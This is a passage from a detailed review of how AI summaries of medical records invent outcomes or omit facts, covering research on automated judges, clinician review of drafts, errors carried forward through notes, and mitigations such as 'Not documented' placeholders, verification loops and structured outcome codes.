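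The paper's proposed explanation draws on AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues in which models compare an original document with an edited copy. The paper reports that models found insertions well, with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5% depending on the type of text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Attention matches a query against the tokens in the input, and deleted text leaves no tokens to match. When Fu and colleagues marked each deletion with a placeholder, the models recovered much of the loss. Placeholders don't help with a real clinical note, because adding one in the right place requires having already found the omission.

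The judge detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. The researchers did this in two ways. One used separate steps, which also graded each fact's importance and flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. The other used a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, and allowed the model to reason at length.

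| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs that give a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no design that checks completeness | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge appears to find the most omissions, but only because it complains about a third of all notes. Listing the facts is a real improvement, although it still misses most omissions. Neither method found many facts that survived as a restatement elsewhere in the note. The thresholds also failed to carry over to notes from commercial scribes, where the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of notes with no verified error. (Some of those notes probably did have omissions, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower.)

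The list of facts accounts for only part of the gain. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 at detecting omissions. Giving it the list raised the score to 0.63, and also requiring a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact raised it to 0.79. Letting the ordinary judge reason for longer, without the list, raised its score to 0.67, but it also got better at detecting added content, so the gap between the two remained.

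Checking a note against a list of facts can miss inventions, because a note can contain every recorded fact and also a false outcome. The version with separate steps scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than any of the eight simple designs. A hospital that adopted it would also need an entailment check.

### A missing outcome that the summary doesn't mention

An invented outcome leaves a sentence that somebody can check. A summary that passes over a missing outcome leaves nothing to check, and here the list of facts doesn't help either. Consider a third summary of the amiodarone record:

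> A 71-year-old woman started amiodarone, and her palpitations eased within a week. Her TSH was slightly raised, and the clinician wrote "recheck".

A summary passes an entailment check if the record supports every statement in it, and passes a check for omissions if it includes every fact in the record. But if a summary that passes both does not mention a repeat result, a reader cannot tell whether the record contains none or the model left one out. Models omit facts more often than they invent them, so a careful reader would have to open the chart to find out.

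None of these detectors checks whether a summary mentions such a gap. VeriFact, CuraView, and the attention and agreement scores evaluate only statements that are in the summary. The fact lists in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* come from the consultation transcript, so they have no entry for a result that nobody mentioned.

A detector for this would need a list, drawn from outside the record, of what a reader expects to find. For a patient on amiodarone with a raised TSH, the list would include a repeat result. The software would check whether the record contains one and, if it doesn't, whether the summary makes that clear. Current judges should be able to handle the second check, because it concerns one specific item in a short text. The first requires searching the whole chart, and a poor search would report gaps that aren't there.

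In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts that a discharge summary should contain, and several language models voted on whether each was there. The results of the vote agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). A clinician could also add a missing result to the list, such as "no repeat TSH on record", but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing.

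## Whether clinicians and later systems notice

Most hospitals that use these tools rely on a clinician to correct the draft before signing it. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for trainees who use AI scribes, points out that this works only if clinicians look for errors and are good at finding them. It says the published evidence covers neither point. In the *Ambient AI in Primary Care* survey of UK general practitioners, 41% of scribe users said they corrected nearly all of the scribe's notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

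### Errors planted in drafts

Researchers can plant errors to measure what reviewers miss. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-generated reply to check, edit and send. Four replies contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

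At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the flawed replies unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least a fifth of them must therefore have edited each flawed reply but left the error in, so a hospital can't treat edits as proof that somebody checked the draft.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed replies on average, and that only one physician dealt with all four. This suggests that nearly all the physicians miss most errors, because if a few careless people had been responsible for most of the misses, many of the others would have caught everything.

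Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that people became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, but they didn't test this by varying the number of flawed drafts. If they are right, reviewers will become worse at catching invented details as models produce fewer of them.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, whereas LLM judges do much worse on omissions. The comparison is based on four errors, which are too few to establish it. These omissions were also unusual because the child's symptoms were in the message, so a physician could see what the reply should have included. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that clinicians may find omissions particularly difficult to identify.

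None of the four errors came from the model filling a gap in the record. A physician could in principle catch all four using the patient's message and medical knowledge, but these wouldn't expose an invented appointment that makes medical sense. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to catch such inventions more often than they catch errors like these four, though this study can't show that.

### Reviewers of discharge notes

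The closest thing to a test of whether clinicians notice gap-filling relies on a single error that the researchers did not plant. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases, then edited a model's drafts for the same cases an hour later. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

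These were favourable conditions, since the physicians had just written up the same patients, and the cases were simple enough to write up by hand in a median of 70 seconds. Removing the invented content had no visible effect on average quality. Blinded raters gave the untouched drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the edited notes 4.38, although agreement between raters was rather poor on this measure.

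In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten residents in New York worked on the records of 100 hospital stays. For each patient, a resident had ten minutes to read the chart, then three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the stay. A physician had written one summary and an Epic tool running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the other, but the resident didn't know which was which.

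Senior physicians then compared the edited accounts in 200 blinded ratings. They judged that the physician's version had fewer "confabulations" (hallucinations and other erroneous entries) in 26% of ratings and that the model's version had fewer in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. Some errors evidently remained after editing, but nobody rated the accounts before the residents edited them, so the study can't show what share of errors the residents caught.

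The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians', which Small and colleagues take as a sign that the model's accounts were better. That may be true, but residents would also make few changes to a fluent account if they didn't notice that some of it was invented. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that the short review time and unfamiliar patients may have made it harder for the residents to detect subtle errors. Every resident had the same time limits, so the study can't test the effect of review time either, and no published study seems to have varied the time and counted the errors caught.

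Review can work well for some errors. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. But misheard words often stand out. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which is odd in a cardiologist's plan. Invented advice to return to the cardiology clinic would have looked normal there, so they could more easily have missed it.

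### Why invented follow-up is hard to spot

The follow-up instructions that models invent are usually plausible. Williams and colleagues noted that those invented by GPT-4 often suited the patient. Reviewers presumably miss plausible inventions more often than odd ones, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested it by planting both kinds in the same drafts.

The claim that a template makes invented text harder to notice is also an inference. An empty "Follow-up" heading might remind the doctor that nobody has arranged any follow-up, and an invented line would remove that reminder. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers the same invented line with and without the heading.

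The time it takes to check a summary is better documented. In the study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. That is a more thorough job than reading a draft before signing it, which the physicians in Seoul did when they finished each note in a median of 32 seconds.

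An invented statement should also take longer to check than a true one. Suppose one note in a chart supports a statement, and a reviewer opens the notes in random order. On average, she will find that note after opening about half of them. If the statement is invented, she has to open every note to establish that none supports it. In a chart with 400 notes, the median in the benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues, she would open about 200 notes for the true statement and 400 for the invented one. Searching for "TSH" would shorten both tasks, but she might miss a letter that says "thyroid bloods". These estimates come from arithmetic, not from observing reviewers, and a doctor who remembers the patient may not need to search at all.

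### Links from the summary to the source

A link to the supporting passage could save clinicians much of the search for it. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a tool that lets clinicians click a sentence in the summary to open the original note at the matching sentence. Forty-six clinicians gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Two of the three researchers work for the company Abstractive Health. The study didn't measure whether the links helped anyone catch an error.

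The tool turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matches it to the source sentence with the most similar numbers. It labels the match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. Like attention, similarity shows what a sentence is about rather than whether the source supports it, so "Her TSH returned to normal" might well be matched to "TSH slightly raised" and labelled "verified". A clinician who clicked the link would see the mistake but might not click, because participants said they liked being able to check important or unexpected statements, and a normal result is rarely unexpected. A correct statement that something is absent may have no source sentence to link to.

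Stanford's MedAgentBrief tool linked every statement in its summaries to the source note during a ten-week pilot on a ward with 11 senior hospital doctors, according to epocrates. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the summaries were safe and errors were rare. The tool also checked its own drafts for hallucinations, so even a reliable count of the remaining errors wouldn't show whether the links had helped.

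### When an AI summary becomes the source

If a reviewer misses an invented detail, the next model to summarise the chart will read it as part of the record. Some products already summarise summaries internally. The Epic tool in New York condensed individual notes, then each day, then the changes between days, before it wrote the final summary. Small and colleagues report that this frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read more text at once and no longer need the intermediate summaries.

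Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when AI-written notes accumulate in the chart. They had seven open models write an account of each of 300 hospital admissions, using records from before language models existed. Then they inserted extra notes and ran the models again. The inserted notes were AI summaries of the earlier notes, copies of clinicians' own text, or template filler, with the same positions and lengths for each kind.

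The table compares the effects of AI summaries and copied problem lists for the main model, Gemma 4 26B. ROUGE-L is a version of ROUGE based on shared words in the same order.

| Change with AI summaries | Inserted text is 10% of the record | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, in percentage points | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Claims per summary | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims supported, in percentage points | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
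| Share of claims contradicted, in percentage points | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy rated by an LLM judge, from 1 to 5 | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

ROUGE-L fell slightly for all seven models. The changes in rated accuracy at 10% and 25% could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues call the overall effect modest, at about half the variation between runs on the same record. They also had a model reword the copied notes without changing their content. This made almost no difference, so the harm seems to come from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

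Supported claims may have fallen because the models included more true details that the clinician had left out, so the fall doesn't show that they invented more. The judge would count such details as unsupported because it compared each claim with the clinician's account of the stay, not with the full record. The summaries also got longer, which left more room for these details.

The second experiment is closer to an invented ending. The researchers chose a diagnosis that wasn't in the record and had a model add it to one passage as an unconfirmed possibility, which they call an overcall. In the comparison record, the model also reworded that passage but didn't add the diagnosis. The researchers counted an overcall as carried forward if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the comparison record.

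Gemma 4 26B carried forward 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Scores for whole summaries barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have no warning. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a statistically detectable change, both under 0.3 percentage points of ROUGE-L, and chance alone would produce three or four.

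A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record, so the published rates include some harmless cases. Seven of the 14 had carried forward, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

A model that repeats an overcall is still faithful to its source. The two models that summarised the original records most accurately also repeated the most overcalls, though they nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, as instructed. Liu and colleagues didn't test invented outcomes, but one such as "returned to normal" has no hedge to preserve, so a faithful model would repeat it as fact.

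They also ran only one round, whereas a note stays in the chart and its errors can spread each time a new summary is written. At 24.6% per summary, the chance that at least one of five summaries repeats an overcall is 1 − 0.754⁵, or about 76%, if the chances are independent and equal. Some statements are probably more likely to be repeated than others, which would make the real figure lower.

Medical knowledge offers limited protection against planted statements, even when they are bad advice. In the Mount Sinai experiment with altered discharge notes, models often repeated recommendations such as drinking cold milk for bleeding, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The error rate was 47%, according to the headline of HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). A model could have rejected the milk advice on medical grounds, but it has no medical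 grounds for rejecting a normal thyroid result.

### Copying forward in real records

The evidence from real charts is anecdotal. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient on medical leave whose record contained errors from AI-written notes. Other clinicians copied the errors into later notes, and the patient said they were creating hurdles while the record was under scrutiny. In KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026), a physician describes a woman who requested her records before seeing a specialist and found a diagnosis of breast cancer, which she had never had. Her doctor had begun using an AI scribe. Neither story shows that a model filled a gap, since the errors could have come from mistranscribed speech or mixed-up details.

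No published study seems to have counted how often clinicians or models copy invented outcomes into later notes. Anecdotes are likely to miss reassuring inventions, since patients have less reason to question good news. To count these cases, researchers would need to keep each AI draft with the text or recording behind it, then trace its unsupported statements through later notes. They couldn't tell from the later notes alone whether a doctor who wrote "thyroid function normal" had copied an invention or seen a real result.

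## What makes a model say that information is missing

Reviewers miss many errors in drafts, so it would be safer if the draft itself stated what the record lacks. Most methods of reducing gap-filling do not aim for this. Cleaned training data and preference training reduce the number of unsupported statements, but a model can achieve that by leaving the subject out. The amiodarone summary would then stop at "recheck", and the next doctor would not learn from it that there is no repeat result.

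### Giving the model something to write

An instruction not to invent anything doesn't tell a model what to write under a heading when the record lacks that information. In the emergency department study, GPT-4 invented follow-up despite such an instruction. Omar and colleagues tried a cautionary prompt against planted details, which reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. If models write likely continuations, a template that allows "Not documented" should work better because it makes a faithful continuation likely.

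Models differ greatly in how often they write "Not documented". *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared SOAP notes that two models wrote from 250 synthetic consultations. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that the researchers, from the health-services company Optum, had fine-tuned on 9,250 pairs of dialogues and notes. Both received the same prompt, which forbade filling gaps and offered "Not documented" for a missing chief complaint (the patient's main reason for the visit). GPT-4.1 also used the phrase under other headings and wrote an average of 3.44 such placeholders per note, while the fine-tuned Gemma wrote none.

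Fine-tuning is the likely reason. The prompt also asked for full headings such as "Subjective", but the small model wrote "S:" in all 250 notes, matching the style of its training notes. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that training examples affect the form of a note more than an instruction does. Clinicians often leave out empty headings, so a model that a hospital fine-tunes on its own clinicians' notes might omit the placeholders the hospital asks for. The experiment can't confirm that fine-tuning is the cause, because the researchers did not run Gemma without it. They also did not run GPT-4.1 without the phrase in its prompt, so the figure of 3.44 does not show how much difference the instruction made.

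The paper prints one consultation's notes in full, for a patient with a benign bone tumour pressing on a nerve. GPT-4.1 wrote "Not documented" for past medical history, allergies, social and family history, and vital signs. The prompt also called for follow-up instructions, but the model wrote neither a follow-up plan nor a placeholder for one.

This is a single note, but it shows why placeholders may help least with missing follow-up. A template needs only a heading to prompt "Vital signs: Not documented", but a general template has no line for a repeat TSH, so somebody has to expect that test before they can write "No repeat TSH is recorded".

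### Clutter and false absences

The four placeholders take up 16 words in a note of roughly 250. People also write brief statements that information is missing. A 2024 poster from the FDA, the US drug regulator, shows two summaries of the same report of an allergic reaction. The human reviewer's 67-word summary includes "Past medical history and concomitant medications were not reported." The 69-word summary by Gemma 2B, an earlier small model, has no such statement, and it adds a "first dose" and a hospital admission that are not in the report.

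The greater harm from clutter is probably that readers pay less attention. If every note has three or four placeholders about routine details, doctors may learn to skip them all, including the one that matters. No published study seems to have measured this.

Fatehi and colleagues report completeness scores of 98.5% for GPT-4.1's notes and 95.2% for the small model's, and they attribute part of the difference to the placeholders. This seems to conflict with their scoring rules. The judge lists the facts in the dialogue and counts how many appear in the note, so a placeholder for something nobody mentioned should not raise the score. The judge may have given credit for placeholders despite its instructions, but the researchers did not rescore the notes without them to check this.

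A false placeholder is more dangerous than a redundant one. If the patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note reads "Allergies: Not documented", the next doctor may assume that nobody asked. The Optum study couldn't measure how often this happened, because its factual check treats every "Not documented" as supported, even when the dialogue contains the information. Only the completeness check could catch a false placeholder, but it looks for facts in six categories (symptoms, findings, diagnoses, medications, procedures and vital signs), and allergies have no category of their own. A note can also pass with up to 10% of the listed facts missing.

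In principle, a false placeholder should be easier to catch than a silent omission, because it shows what to search for. Automatic judges do poorly with omissions that leave no trace. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* suggests that these are common even in notes by doctors, since missing facts made up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies of all grades in the PriMock57 notes. A dedicated check could search the source for each item marked "Not documented", one at a time, but no study seems to have tested this.

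### Checking the draft and rewriting the faults

The same Optum study tested a verification loop, which works like this:

1. The generator, GPT-4.1 or the small model, writes a note from the transcript.
2. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists the claims in each section and checks them against the transcript. It also checks whether the note covers the facts in the transcript and whether its sections fit together.
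3. The judge sorts the unsupported claims by type and severity.
4. The program accepts the note or returns it to the generator with a list of faults for each section.
5. The generator rewrites the note. The program keeps the new text only for sections with faults and copies the other sections unchanged.

The loop repeats until the note passes or the loop reaches its round limit. The restriction in step 5 is there because instructions alone had failed. When the small model was told to add missing facts and leave the rest alone, it damaged sections that had already passed. For example, it pasted the plan into the assessment.

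| Rounds allowed | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, notes accepted | GPT-4.1, notes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no rewriting) | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 83.2% | Not run |

A note counts as accepted here if it passes the researchers' own checker, and the loop rewrites each note specifically to pass it. The dialogues are synthetic, and no clinician judged the results. The checker accepts only 32.4% of the reference notes that came with the dialogues, mainly because it requires notes to be more complete than these are.

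Much of the improvement therefore has little to do with removing invented details. Between one round and five, the small model's completeness rose by 12.7 points. Its critical hallucinations also fell, from 26 to 6 across the 250 notes, which is the best evidence that the loop removes dangerous inventions. But Fatehi and colleagues found that low factual accuracy contributed to only 5% of the rejections among the 62 notes that still failed after three rounds.

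The checker also allows some kinds of gap-filling. An "invented finding" counts against a note's factual score, but a statement that is "clinically reasonable but never stated" does not. "Thyroid function returned to normal" could be classed as either. A separate rule blocks any note with an unsupported claim of either type that the judge rates critical. Before the check begins, the judge discards general remarks in the plan, such as "monitor symptoms".

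In the two printed notes, the small model wrote that follow-up "will be scheduled to monitor recovery", while GPT-4.1 wrote nothing about follow-up. Either GPT-4.1 left out a plan that was in the dialogue, or the small model made one up. Yet both notes received a perfect factual score, and GPT-4.1's also scored 100% for completeness.

Even a perfect loop of this kind might not produce statements that information is missing. The rewriting prompt requires the generator to delete any claim it can't correct without inventing something, so it could delete an invented thyroid result without adding that the record doesn't contain one.

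With GPT-4.1, a finished note cost about 12 cents, 91% of which went on verification. The small model ran on the researchers' own computer but needed more rounds, and took a median of 172 seconds per note, compared with 61 for GPT-4.1. Using the small model first and sending its failures to GPT-4.1 produced an accepted note for 249 of the 250 consultations, at about 20 cents each.

### A loop that reads the model's attention

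Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, use the summarising model's own attention weights to help decide what to rewrite. Their system first shortens the source by keeping a fixed share of its sentences, then drafts a summary. For each word of the draft, it calculates how much of the model's attention went to the source rather than to the summary so far:

> score = average over attention heads of (attention to the source ÷ attention to all the text so far)

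A word scores 0.6 if the model wrote it with 60% of its attention on the source. The system averages these scores over each sentence and flags any sentence whose average is below a threshold or that fails an entailment check. It then prompts the model to rewrite them.

The entailment check matters because attention alone can miss an invented result, as with ClinTrace. Piya and Beheshti's instructions rule out plausible inference, so the check should flag "returned to normal". But they require explicit support for every statement, so the system might delete "the record contains no repeat result" even if that is true. Fatehi and colleagues' checker has the opposite fault, since it passes every placeholder, even a false one.

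Two other features could let an invention through or create one. The loop stops when a round produces no newly flagged sentences, even if an old one is still there, so an invented result that survives its first rewrite could reach the reader. And the rewriting step sees only the shortened source. If the shortening removed "Recheck", the rewritten summary could not mention it. (The published formula for choosing sentences would give them all the same score, because the attention weights from each word add up to 1. The software presumably calculates something else.)

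In a survey, 23 people compared an ordinary model's summary with a revised version for each of three cases. They rated the severity of hallucinations at 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5 in the originals and 1.9 to 2.1 in the revised versions. This large difference comes from only three clinical notes, whose original summaries were known to contain hallucinations. Across the full test sets, an LLM judge's scores differed much less, at 1.88 for AgenticSum and 2.11 for Llama 3.2 3B on hospital notes, and 2.08 and 2.20 on consultations. Neither test included a count of statements of absence.

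### Asking the clinician

A loop can only compare a summary with the source. If only the doctor knows the missing fact, the software could prompt the doctor for it. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) at Amazon first examined why facts were missing from draft notes. They had a model draft notes from the transcripts of 3,000 US primary-care visits, then compared the drafts with notes from the patients' records. A model assigned a cause to each fact missing from the drafts.

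| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% |
| It was an examination finding or vital sign that nobody said aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers implied it | 11.2% |
| The speakers used everyday words where the record is specific | 2.6% |
| Speech recognition garbled it | 0.8% |
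| Other | 5.6% |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that a short question to the clinician could recover about 47% of the missing facts, mostly the unspoken findings and implied facts. No person checked the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

They also show that whether "Not documented" is accurate depends on what the model received. The phrase would be true of the transcript if a blood pressure was never spoken, but false for the 14.9% that the model dropped. For the third that were in the chart, it would be true of the transcript, but a doctor could take it to mean the whole record, so "Not mentioned in this consultation" would be safer.

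In Cohen and colleagues' system, a model drafts a note, asks a clinician one question of up to 20 words, receives an answer of up to five words, and updates the draft. It can ask up to five questions, or stop earlier if it has no useful question left. With five questions allowed, the notes' average completeness rose from 46.9% to 48.8%. This closed less than 4% of the gap to full completeness, even though the clinician was simulated and had access to the reference note.

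One reason seems to be that the system asked few questions. The researchers ran it on the 3,000 visits with limits of one, three and five questions, and it asked 9,088, or about one per run. Each question raised completeness by an average of 1.6 points. The researchers prompted the model to stop if the draft already covered the transcript, but a draft can do that and still lack an examination finding that nobody said aloud. To detect such a gap, the system needed information about what a reader would expect in the note, which neither the transcript nor the draft contains.

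Tests on altered transcripts from ACI-Bench fit this explanation. When the researchers deleted parts of the conversation, completeness fell by 26.0 points, and five questions recovered 4.6 of them. When they replaced facts with vague references, such as "same as last time" for a dose of metformin, completeness fell by 19.6 points, and the questions recovered 6.3. The model can tell from a vague reference that something is missing, which it may not be able to do when a turn has been deleted.

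Asking can also make a note worse. About 8% of the questions about notes lowered completeness. Across these questions and the harmful ones from a similar test on diagnosis codes, 40% got an answer that added nothing new, but the model rewrote its output anyway. In another 32%, the simulated clinician filled a gap itself by supplying a detail, such as a dose or the side of the body, that the source did not document.

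The completeness score counts only recovered facts, so it can't show whether the questions reduced the number of invented facts. The study didn't measure the burden on clinicians either. Questions are useful for an AI scribe because the doctor has just seen the patient and can say whether a test is still due. They are less useful for a summary of old notes, because the doctor who wrote "recheck" may have left, and the current one may know nothing beyond what the notes say.

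### A code for an unknown outcome

People who monitor the safety of medicines have long had to handle reports that omit the patient's outcome. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a reaction and a suspect drug. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets the electronic format for exchanging these reports, E2B(R3). According to its guide, most reports lack some of the information the format can hold.

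The format nevertheless requires an outcome for every reaction, "at the time of the last observation". The sender chooses one of six codes:

| Code | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown |
| 1 | Recovered or resolved |
| 2 | Recovering or resolving |
| 3 | Not recovered, not resolved or ongoing |
| 4 | Recovered or resolved, with lasting effects |
| 5 | Fatal |

Like a heading in a template, a required field needs an entry, but in this format the entry can be "unknown". This was deliberate. According to an archived FDA draft of an earlier version, the format provides for unknown values where this seemed important, such as for the outcome.

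Suppose the doctor had reported the amiodarone patient's raised TSH as a suspected reaction. Code 0 would be reasonable, since nobody knows how it turned out. Code 3 would also be defensible, because the TSH was still raised at the last measurement. Code 1, the equivalent of "returned to normal", would have no support. Stating the outcome as of the last observation stops the reader from assuming that the entry describes the patient today.

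For some other fields, the sender can give a reason for a missing value. The date when a reaction ended, for example, can carry a code for "not asked", "asked but unknown", or information withheld, perhaps for privacy. These codes are more informative than "Not documented", but only if the sender knows the reason. A record that omits the value usually omits the reason too, so a model that chose "not asked" would be inventing a fact about the doctor.

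The codes leave some ambiguity. The box for a life-threatening reaction accepts "true" or "no information", and ICH tells senders to leave it blank if the reaction was not serious. A blank can therefore mean that the patient's life was not in danger or that nobody reported whether it was.

No study seems to have tested whether models choose code 0 when they should. The approach suits outcomes because every reaction report needs one, so a committee could define the field in advance. A hospital could do the same for a few predictable items, such as the results of tests pending at discharge, but it could not define a field for everything a reader of a patient's chart might expect.

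### Would a guardrail catch an invented recovery?

Safety staff often need a report as prose, and a model that writes it could lose the "unknown" that the code preserved. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a model fine-tuned to turn Japanese side-effect reports from the drug company GSK into English narratives. The model was weak by current standards. Reviewers found errors about drug names in 59% of 210 narratives and errors about side effects in 66%. The researchers built three guardrails around the model.

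One check flags input documents that do not resemble side-effect reports. It does not affect what the model writes about a genuine report.

Another check compares drug names. If a name appears only in the report or only in the narrative, the system stops the narrative and sends it for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, this caught every drug name the model had made up. It would not catch "the patient recovered", which contains no drug name. The researchers applied the same matching to terms for side effects, but an invented recovery would probably pass that too, because "the rash resolved" repeats a reaction already in the report and changes only its outcome. Matching side effects was also unreliable, and often found mismatches even in the human translations.

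The remaining guardrail highlights words that the model was unsure of. It measures uncertainty as entropy, using the probabilities p that the model gave to each possible next token:

> entropy = −Σ p log p

If a model gives "recovered" and "unknown" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "recovered" 0.9 and "unknown" 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. As with the comparison of several outputs, a common outcome such as recovery would therefore show little uncertainty even when the model invented it, and the system would be less likely to highlight it.

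Narratives that reviewers judged clinically accurate had higher uncertainty on average than inaccurate ones, whereas the guardrail relies on inaccurate narratives having higher uncertainty. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may be overconfident where it is most likely to be wrong. They report no significant difference in uncertainty for narratives with a wrong side effect or outcome. The FDA team also tried token probabilities and found no meaningful pattern, even in an answer that Gemma 2B had made up entirely after receiving an incomplete prompt.

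So none of the three guardrails would reliably catch an invented recovery. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that their system also doesn't prevent errors about what happened when a patient stopped or restarted a drug, though they class these among the errors that should never occur.

A simple rule could do better by blocking any narrative in which the patient recovers when the outcome code is 0, for unknown, and sending it to a person. Hakim and colleagues do not name the outcome code among their model's structured inputs, but E2B(R3) requires one, so the check should be possible for any report in that format. It would work only if whoever chose the code had not guessed. An ordinary clinical record has no such code, so software would first have to establish from the notes that the outcome is unknown.
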